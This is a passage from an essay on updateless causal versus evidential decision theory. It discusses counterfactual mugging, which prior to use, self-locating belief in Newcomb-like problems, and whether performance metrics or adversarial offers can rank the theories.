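E[U | do(π = refuse)] = E[U | π = refuse] = $0.

UCDT and UEDT pay the $100, while CDT and EDT condition on tails, compare −$100 with $0, and refuse. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Joe Carlsmith asked for a case that separates an updateless agent from one who ranks policies using everything she knows, and Demski offered this one. The second agent knows that the coin landed tails, so she values the policy of paying at −$100.

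Paying here is harder to accept than leaving the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb. An agent who leaves the $1,000 has a million dollars in front of her because of her policy. An agent who pays Omega has gained nothing from being a payer and never will. Her policy also had no effect on the coin, whereas the agent's policy in Transparent Newcomb affected whether she saw a full box.

That difference suggests a compromise in which the agent ignores only the observations that her policy might have influenced and conditions on all the others. She would ignore the full box and the termite letter, so she would one-box and refuse to pay when she gets the letter. She would take the coin into account, so she would also refuse to pay Omega. But before the toss she would pay almost $4,950 to bind herself to pay Omega, so she would want to be a different kind of agent, as a CDT agent would before Newcomb's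 problem.

The case for paying starts from this conflict between her earlier and later wishes. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* names such dynamic inconsistency as the problem the theory is meant to solve. Someone who faced a hundred muggings with a hundred separate coins would make $495,000 on average by being someone who pays. But an agent who expects the muggings can bind herself in advance to pay, and even a CDT agent would do so. The dispute is about an agent who first hears of Omega when it asks for her money. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against her present preferences. Some of these rest on the rationality of not reconsidering a plan, so they don't apply to an agent who never had one.

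Schmied (2026), in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, thinks that these agents need a metaphysical reason. His own example is an AI that somebody blackmails the instant it is created, before it can commit itself to anything. He finds three ways to make sense of its refusing to pay:

- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing it ensures that nobody blackmails it there.
- Its refusal makes the reality in which it was blackmailed impossible, so that something else happened instead.
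- It may be the abstract computation that the blackmailer's prediction depends on, rather than the physical machine.

The second does not carry over to counterfactual mugging, because paying is consistent with the coin having landed tails. The first does carry over, because if there is also a branch where the coin landed heads, and the agent cares equally about both branches, then giving up $100 in this one is correlated with receiving $10,000 in the other. She can therefore have reason to pay without being updateless. Stastny observes that preferences about other worlds lead an EDT agent to pay, but not an orthodox CDT agent, who can't cause anything in the other branch.

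Wei Dai replied under Schmied's post that he had been open about the metaphysics of his 2009 proposal. By default, it assumed that all mathematical structures might physically exist, or that an agent might care about them directly even if they don't. Schmied calls the second option a formal trick, because he doubts that anyone cares about a world they don't at some level believe is real. This dismissal is too quick, since people sometimes regret what would have happened to others had things gone differently. However, such regret doesn't show that they would pay $100 to improve that world.

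One could also say, without giving a metaphysical reason, that rationality consists in following the best policy. In a comment on the *Reframing* post, Dai resists the idea that an agent should force her future self to be irrational. He would first want to rule out a more elegant account, on which she does what is rational at all times. That is an attractive aim for a theory, but it gives someone who already knows the coin landed tails no independent reason to give up her money.

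The strongest intuitions against updatelessness come from cases with higher stakes. Schmied adapts a case from William MacAskill in which the agent must take one of two boxes. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take her hours to clean up. The left box holds a real bomb, which she can see and which will burn her to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there if and only if it predicted that she would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion.

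A policy of taking the left box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise has no downside. A policy of taking the right box almost certainly means cleaning. Unless burning is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning, both updateless theories recommend the left box, even to an agent who sees the bomb and will burn. The compromise rule gives the same advice, since the bomb depends on her policy. Schmied reports that Wolfgang Schwarz calls such a recommendation "insane". Schmied's own commitment theory accepts the act but explains it as loyalty to a past self, not as the rational choice in the moment. A defender of UCDT or UEDT who wants to call it rational has to say that the agent's certainty about the bomb is irrelevant to what she should choose.

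### Which prior

The figure of $4,950 already assumes a particular state of knowledge, in which the agent knows that Omega offers this bet but doesn't yet know how the coin landed. Suppose she goes back further, to before she knew that Omega existed. From there she might give some probability m to meeting Omega, and some probability n to meeting a different being, who hands $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. The policy of paying then beats the policy of refusing by

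$4,950 × m − $10,000 × n.

If n is more than about half of m, she should refuse. Meeting Omega doesn't change this, because an updateless agent who ranks policies from that earlier position does not use the meeting to revise m and n. Yet if she starts from the moment after Omega explains the bet, she should pay. (The second being is invented, but a sufficiently ignorant agent could not rule it out.)

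Demski treats this as a basic problem for updateless theories and asks in the *MIRI/OP exchange*, "which prior? How much information should we use / not use?" He also wonders whether realistic agents have a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent states of belief. He says it is reasonable to think that updatelessness is doomed and that theorists must justify paying Omega some other way.

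UEDT needs a prior as much as UCDT does, although it doesn't need a date for an intervention. There is an argument that evidentialists, at least, have a principled reason to use their earliest prior. A commenter on the *Reframing* post says that EDT with updating "double counts". To illustrate the charge with invented numbers, suppose that the universe contains a vast number of copies of an agent, and each one tests the same claim, which is equally likely to be true or false. Each test is right 99% of the time. The agent's test result is "true", and she may bet on the claim, winning $1 if it is true and losing L dollars if it is false. Every copy with the same result will decide as she does, and she cares about their total winnings.

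After updating, she is 99% confident that the claim is true. As an evidentialist, she also notes that if it is true, 99% of the copies bet with her, and if it is false, only 1% do. She therefore bets if

0.99 × 0.99 × $1 > 0.01 × 0.01 × L,

that is, if L is below $9,801. Before the test, the policy of betting on "true" was worth having only if

0.5 × 0.99 × $1 > 0.5 × 0.01 × L,

so only if L was below $99. The test result has entered the first calculation twice, once through her confidence and once through the number of copies who share it. UEDT counts it once.

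Schmied answers that EDT does not double count in a small world without copies, so the argument depends on the universe being large. An agent learns this from physical observations. If she keeps this knowledge but discards everything she has learned about herself, she is only selectively updateless. The argument gives an evidentialist a reason not to update on a test result that her copies share, but it doesn't determine which background knowledge she should keep.

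The choice is even harder when the bet depends on a mathematical fact. Omega could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of π, paying out if it is odd and asking for $100 if it is even. Before anyone computes the digit, the bet looks as good as the one on the coin. Once the agent learns that the digit is even, it knows that Omega pays the $10,000 in no possible world. Stastny finds it nonsensical to have preferences about impossible worlds, and sees no compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts that one knew from the start. Dai grants in his comments on Schmied's post that it seems to make no sense to suppose that all impossible worlds exist. He adds that his early versions of updateless decision theory do update on mathematics, and that his attempt to change this was not very satisfying.

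### Agents who had not thought of everything

An agent who never revises her prior can also keep losing money because of an old mistake. In the opening example of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega returns a week after the mugging and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. Her prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so the calculation gives the same result and she pays again. If Omega comes every week for a year, she loses $5,200 on a coin that she has known since the first week landed tails. LessWrong's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that a theory which always maximises expected utility by its original prior "in some senses, does not learn".

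Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider a prior that leaves something out. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, and so before thinking of everything that matters. Their example is a game of Chicken, in which each driver either dares or swerves. Alice's opponent predicts her policy and then moves first. If he swerves and she dares, she gets 0. If he dares and she swerves, she gets −1, and if both dare, she gets −10.

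Against an opponent who responds sensibly to his prediction, Alice should have the policy of always daring. He foresees it and swerves. But there may also be a "crazy" type of opponent, who dares whatever she does. If c is her prior probability of meeting one, then:

U(always dare) = −10c.

U(swerve if he dares) = −1.

Alice should swerve if c, her prior probability that her opponent is crazy, is above 1/10. The threshold doesn't apply to her probability after seeing him dare. If she always dared and updated after seeing him dare, she would be certain that he was crazy, since a sensible opponent would have swerved.

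Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy opponents, so she settles on always daring. She thinks of them only after her opponent has dared. A "closed-minded" updateless agent ignores the new idea and crashes. An "open-minded" one asks what value of c she should have started with, by her present standards, and follows the policy that would have been best with that value. If she thinks she should have treated both types as equally likely, c is 1/2 and she swerves.

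Open-mindedness keeps the early standpoint but lets Alice improve the beliefs that go with it. It also lets others exploit her. A sensible opponent who foresees this will dare, because his daring makes her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would get 0. Macé and colleagues prove that no updateless agent whose awareness can grow will always both follow the policy that is best by her revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property, which seems right if the revised prior really is better. They leave open how to set that prior, so open-mindedness specifies when Alice should revise c but not its new value.

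### An agent who might be the prediction

A causal theorist can support one-boxing without adopting an earlier standpoint. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs a perfect simulation of the agent. The simulated agent has the same experiences as the real one, so an agent facing the boxes can't tell which one she is. If she is simulated, her act causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, while if she is real, it only determines whether she also takes the $1,000.

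Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 and cares only about the real agent's money. Cooper and colleagues calculate how much better one-boxing is under ordinary CDT:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

She should one-box if her credence that she is the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001. The same reasoning works for counterfactual mugging if Omega responds to heads by simulating an agent who has been told "tails". If her credence that she is that agent is 1/2, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. This matches the updateless figure, even though she has conditioned on everything Omega told her. Stastny notes that Omega is then not strictly honest, since it has lied to the simulation about the coin.

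Stastny has other doubts. Simulating a powerful agent in detail takes a lot of computation, and a rough simulation might choose differently. Omega could also simulate a version of the agent with different aims, such as one who wants staplers when the agent herself wants paperclips. The simulated version's behaviour would show Omega how the agent reasons, but a CDT agent who wants staplers has no reason to earn paperclips for somebody else. Schmied also points out that a predictor with a 60% success rate need not simulate anyone closely. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with the prediction, because anything that reliably acts as she does is, for practical purposes, a copy of her.

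The agent also needs a rule for assigning credences to the situations she might be in. Suppose the predictor is 75% accurate because it tosses a coin, simulates her on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. "Halfing" keeps her credence in heads and tails at 1/2 each and gives her a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirding" makes her credence in each situation proportional to the expected number of copies of her in it, which raises that chance to 1/3. CDT one-boxes under either rule, but Stastny warns that combining some of these rules with some decision theories lets a bookmaker guarantee the agent a loss.

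Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if an agent uses thirding, and everything that depends on her policy is an exact copy of her, then CDT permits every policy that is best in advance. Jessica Taylor reached a similar conclusion in 2016 for "memoryless" environments, in which an agent's act can depend only on what she observes at that moment.

"Permits" is weaker than it sounds. A policy passes the test if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate at the place where she finds herself. Take the driver who gets 1 for leaving at the first of two identical exits, 0 for leaving at the second, and 2 for driving past both. If she leaves with probability q at each exit, her expected utility in advance is

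V(q) = q + 2(1 − q)².

Cooper and colleagues restate a theorem that CDT with thirding permits exactly those policies where a small shift towards any single act would not increase this quantity to first order. It permits always driving on (q = 0) and always leaving (q = 1). It also permits leaving three times out of four, which is the worst policy available, worth only 0.875, because the curve is flat at its minimum.

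Cooper and colleagues extend the result from exact copies to predictors, twins and anything else whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They describe the dependence by a function, F, from the agent's probability of choosing an act to the other party's. How far they can go depends on F:

- If F is a polynomial of a suitable kind, they can treat the other party as running a fixed number of simulations of the agent. CDT with thirding then permits the best policy.
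- If F is merely continuous, they can approximate it with more and more simulations. Some sequence of policies that CDT permits in the approximations comes ever closer to the best policies in the original problem.
- If F is differentiable, they can do without simulations. The agent weights her credence in being each dependent party by how strongly it responds to small changes in her policy, and CDT again permits the best policy.

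In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice with no memory of the first time and must cooperate both times for it to count. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. CDT permits her to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy and worth about 2.19 to her. It also permits always defecting, worth about 2.08, and cooperating with probability of about 0.36, which is again the worst policy and worth about 1.68. A UEDT agent would choose the best policy, but a CDT agent who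 starts out expecting to defect has no reason to do otherwise.

The method can fail when F is discontinuous, as it would be if a predictor filled the box only for agents certain to one-box. Cooper and colleagues report that for some problems with discontinuous dependence, no reasonable rule for self-locating belief will always lead CDT to permit the best policy. They also show that their results need the assumption that, once the policies are fixed, each party randomises independently every time it acts.

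The "best policy" in their theorems is the one with the highest E[U | π], so the modified beliefs make CDT agree with UEDT, not with physical UCDT. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy, an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be either player, and who cares only about the original's payoff, gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by cooperating. UCDT would have her defect. The formal results would even cover the predictor who reads only genes, since F gives the probability of a full box given her policy, whatever the reason for the correlation. But she would have to believe that she might be the result of a genetic test to one-box there on causal grounds. That is less plausible than believing she might be a detailed simulation of herself, because a genetic test has no experiences that she could mistake for her own.

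## Whether a measure of performance can rank the two theories

Cooper and colleagues judge policies by UEDT's formula, so their theorems can't show whether UEDT is better than UCDT. A fairer test would use a score that doesn't depend on either formula, such as how much money each kind of agent earns.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the argument as a conversation between two game-show contestants, Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. The transparent box holds $10,000, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Over many rounds, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $110,000. Erica argues that if making a choice over and over would leave someone poorer, it can't be rational to make it even once.

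Chloe replies that Erica had more money in front of her. She reminds Erica of another contestant, Fred, who saw $100 in one transparent cup and $10 in another and took only the $100. The predictor had put the $100 there because it expected him to leave the $10. Erica had found her first cup empty and taken the $10 from the second. Fred did better than Erica, but she says they faced different choices and agrees that he should have taken the extra $10. Chloe thinks one-boxers and two-boxers also faced different choices with the opaque boxes, since most two-boxers were choosing between $10,000 and nothing, and most one-boxers between $1,010,000 and $1,000,000.

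Chloe therefore proposes comparing the two acts on the same set of boxes. Nine in ten of the boxes that one-boxers face are full, so one-boxing averages $900,000 on that set and two-boxing would average $910,000. Only one in ten of the boxes that two-boxers face is full, so one-boxing would average $100,000 on that set and two-boxing averages $110,000. Two-boxing is $10,000 ahead on both sets.

A defender of UCDT or UEDT can't agree with Erica about Fred, because he did what both theories recommend. To count his $100 as a success, the defender has to say that people who see different things in the cups can still be facing the same problem.

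Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* discusses a case from Arntzenius in which EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win her bet. If she will win, a bet on the Red Sox wins more, and if she will lose, it loses less, so EDT always bets on the Red Sox and loses $0.70 on average. CDT bets on the Yankees and gains $0.70 on average. Both updateless theories rank policies from before the announcement, so both rank always betting on the Yankees above always betting on the Red Sox.

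Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, answers that these losses were not foreseeable from what the agent knew when she chose. Once she hears that she will win, she can expect more from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz replies that Ahmed is measuring foreseeable success by EDT's own formula. Schwarz would compare only agents for whom everything outside their control is the same, which favours two-boxing. He admits that he can't justify this restriction without assuming what is in dispute, and concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

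### Three yardsticks

The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that someone might mean by calling one decision theory better than another. Its list includes these three yardsticks:

- **Change only the act.** A miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice and leaves everything else as it was.
- **Replace the algorithm.** The miracle happens when the agent gets her programming, before any predictor has modelled it.
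- **Compare actual agents.** There is no miracle, and we simply average the winnings of the agents who have each algorithm.

They give different results for Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and for the predictor who reads only the agent's genes:

| Yardstick | Newcomb's problem | Predictor who reads genes | Theory it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the act | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | CDT |
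| Replace the algorithm | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | UCDT |
| Compare actual agents | One-boxing, by $979,000 | One-boxing, by $799,000 | UEDT |

EDT does as well as UEDT on the last measure in these two problems, but it does worse in Transparent Newcomb, where its followers average $11,000.

Each theory scores best on the measure of the quantity it maximises. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is probably no fact about which theory is best until someone says what she wants it for. A programmer deciding what code to write has a reason to care about the second measure, because writing the code is a replacement of that kind, but an agent already facing the decision has no such obvious reason.

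Caspar Oesterheld makes a similar argument in his post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* He says that there is no agreed way to assess which theory does better, even on a single problem. He suspects that settling on a metric is about as hard as settling on a decision theory, because each plausible metric corresponds fairly directly to a plausible theory.

*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) extends this doubt to beliefs as well as decisions. It argues that "winning" either allows a very wide range of beliefs and choices to count as rational, or brings in an objective unrelated to what the agent ultimately wants. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018), by contrast, takes success seriously as a test, but still denies that EDT agents' winnings in Newcomb's problem vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise. Transparent Newcomb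 and the baseball bets support this claim about EDT. But UCDT and UEDT both succeed in those cases, so the cases can't rank them.

Kollin has a separate objection to comparing FDT with CDT by their winnings. FDT earns more against a twin because it treats every instance of an algorithm as the same agent. He imagines a "genetic decision theory" that treats everyone with the same genes as one agent. It would cooperate with an identical twin and "outperform" CDT too, but nobody would take this as evidence that people are their genes. One reader answered that experience can refute the genetic view, because identical twins sometimes choose differently. Kollin agreed that the view is bad, but said this is because it is inaccurate, not because of its winnings.

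His objection does not apply to UCDT and UEDT with physical causation, since both treat the agent as a particular physical thing. The theories differ only in which probabilities the agent should use, so Oesterheld's doubt is the relevant one.

### Simulated tournaments

Some of Kollin's readers suggested settling the matter by experiment. The political scientist Robert Axelrod organised tournaments in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another many times. A larger simulation could confront programs with predictors, blackmailers and rescuers to find which programs end up richest.

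Another reader objected that the result would depend on how often each problem comes up, unless one theory did at least as well as its rivals in every problem. Kollin agreed. FDT agents would do better than others if counterfactual muggings were common enough, but worse if there were many cases like Schwarz's, in which an agent has a child to make her own existence more likely. Schwarz adds in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone might set out to punish FDT agents, in which case building one would be unwise.

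Even choosing a single problem would not be enough to rank UCDT and UEDT, because the result also depends on how the organisers set up the tournament. If they use the predictor who reads genes and assign the programs by lot, two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead. If they instead recruit people who already have their policies, one-boxers finish far ahead. The setup also matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3. UEDT agents outscore UCDT agents if the organisers give both twins the same program, but defecting scores higher if they reprogram only one twin. The organisers therefore have to choose between the second and third yardsticks before the tournament begins.

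Schwarz also points out that an engineer can change what an agent wants. If the agent cares about her twin's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is better whatever the twin does, because it raises their combined score from 3 to 4 if the twin cooperates and from 2 to 3 if the twin defects. A CDT or UCDT agent with these preferences would cooperate, and she would succeed because of her preferences rather than a better decision theory.

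### Paying to lose

Voluntary loss looks like a more neutral test. A two-boxer can blame the predictor for the empty box, but not for a loss she could have avoided by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) devised such a case, the "Adversarial Offer", in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes, B1 or B2, or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he has no means of randomizing his choice that she can't predict.

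If he buys either box, it contains money only when she was wrong:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT tells him to keep his dollar. For CDT, the boxes are as they are, whatever he does. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted B1 and B2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. B1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a chance of 1/2 or more of being full. Buying that box is worth at least

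0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50,

and CDT tells him to buy. As soon as he has paid, he updates on his choice and agrees with the seller that his box is worth only $0.75.

The expected loss depends on probabilities that a causal theorist rejects, so Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to produce a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the boxes go on sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it, as an outside observer would. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that is certain to lose money a Dutch book.

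Whether ranking policies helps depends on when the policy is chosen. If UCDT places the replacement before the prediction, each policy of buying is worth −$0.25 and declining is worth $0, so the buyer declines. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a "policy-CDT" that commits to a policy only just before the first decision. It never pays the $0.20, because refusing both offers is certain to cost less. But it still buys a box, because the seller has already made her prediction by then.

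They find this dependence on the first decision awkward. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under policy-CDT, she one-boxes if she chooses her policy on Thursday, before the scan. Without the peppermint decision, she first decides on Saturday, after the scan, and two-boxes.

### Can such a case separate UCDT from UEDT?

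UCDT and UEDT would recommend different choices if the seller read only the buyer's genes, a case Oesterheld and Conitzer do not test. Suppose one gene makes people more likely to have a policy of buying B1, another does the same for B2, and the seller is again right 75% of the time. Under UCDT the buyer buys, because replacing his policy can't change his genes or what the seller has put in the boxes. Under UEDT his policy is evidence about his genes, so buying has an expected value of −$0.25 and he declines.

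If 1,000 UCDT agents buy, half of them choosing each box, they pay $1,000 in total and 250 of them find $3. Together they lose $250, while UEDT agents lose nothing. If an experimenter had assigned the boxes by coin toss, half the buyers would have found $3 and the group would have gained $500, which is the expected gain under UCDT.

Every buyer had a full box in front of him and could also have declined to buy, so we cannot excuse the losers by saying they "were offered less." This makes the case better evidence for UEDT than the million dollars in Newcomb's problem.

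But a similar scheme takes money from UEDT agents. Suppose everyone with gene G received $1,000,000 at birth in an account that she can't yet inspect. A collector now asks for $1,000 and offers nothing in return. As in the earlier gene case, half of all people have G, including 90% of those with a policy of paying and 10% of those with a policy of refusing. Then:

E[U | π = pay] = $900,000 − $1,000 = $899,000.

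E[U | π = refuse] = $100,000.

E[U | do(π = pay)] = $500,000 − $1,000 = $499,000.

E[U | do(π = refuse)] = $500,000.

A UEDT agent pays and a UCDT agent keeps her money. An evidentialist will point out that payers are richer on average, and a causal theorist will answer that each payer gave away $1,000 for nothing. Counting money lost to other people therefore doesn't produce a neutral ranking either.

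A sure loss doesn't provide a measure for ranking the two theories unless the loss is sure under both. Suppose a policy loses money in every case to which either theory gives any weight, while refusing all deals costs nothing. The policy then has a negative expected value under both theories, so neither recommends it. If the gene-reading seller never errs, everyone who buys from her loses $1. But this loss is sure only on the evidential calculation. UCDT still gives weight to cases in which the buyer's chosen box is full, because giving him a policy would not change the boxes.

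The two schemes differ in how well they work on agents who know which theory they follow. Every UEDT agent pays the collector, so once an agent takes into account that she follows UEDT, paying gives her no evidence about her genes. UCDT can leave a buyer indifferent between B1 and B2, so his genes might still influence which one he chooses, even if he knows that he follows UCDT.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) questions whether anyone could set up the original offer. As the buyer leans towards B1, he becomes more confident that it is empty, which makes B2 look better. As he then leans towards B2, the reverse happens. For a similarly unstable problem, the paper argues that realistic CDT reasoning would amount to choosing at random. A rule against randomising would then forbid the buyer to use CDT. The paper leaves open whether this also applies to the Adversarial Offer.

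Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this kind of objection by showing that the seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can still profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and about $2.22. People are often predictable even when they try not to be. By October 2020, one rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly. The buyer could toss a coin to decide, but she could watch for the toss and empty the boxes if she saw it. This reply is convincing for programs and predictable people, though a seller with only genetic information would find prediction much harder.

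A causal theorist has an alternative to UEDT even where the seller can profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might use several probability distributions, including one in which B1 is probably empty and one in which B2 is probably empty, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. The buyer then buys neither box, but still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. UCDT could adopt the same rule against the gene-reading seller.

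### Judging the theories by their verdicts

If money can't settle the dispute, one could score the theories by how often they agree with intuition. DiGiovanni (2026) thinks, in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, that this gets the order of justification wrong. On this view, to say that an agent should choose an act is to say that she has decisive reasons for it. A strong feeling that she should choose it can help her look for those reasons, but it is not another reason. DiGiovanni compares someone who relies on such feelings to a gambler who feels he should play an unfamiliar dice game and then picks probabilities that make playing profitable.

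The intuitions would not favour one theory anyway. DiGiovanni shares the common intuitions that an agent should smoke in the smoking lesion problem and cooperate with her twin. At face value, the first supports UCDT and the second supports UEDT. The reason for smoking seems to be that decisions should not aim at good news, but cooperating with a twin looks like aiming at good news too. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, he asks whether an agent can justify cooperating without appealing to the news, and suggests that she might end up accepting the evidential view if she can't. He also warns against deciding that people are algorithms just to get the cooperative verdict.

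Intuitions might still be evidence of good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni thinks this evidence is weak where people get little feedback on whether their intuitions track good reasons. That seems right about predictors who read genes, since nobody has had to deal with them. He gives an argument of Joe Carlsmith's as an example of a better kind. Carlsmith argues that if physics fixes both the past and the future, regarding oneself as making a difference to the past is no stranger than regarding oneself as making a difference to the future. If this is right, UEDT's concern with genes is less odd than it looks. A causal theorist can reply that installing a different policy would change what the agent does later but not the genes she was born with, even if physics fixes both.
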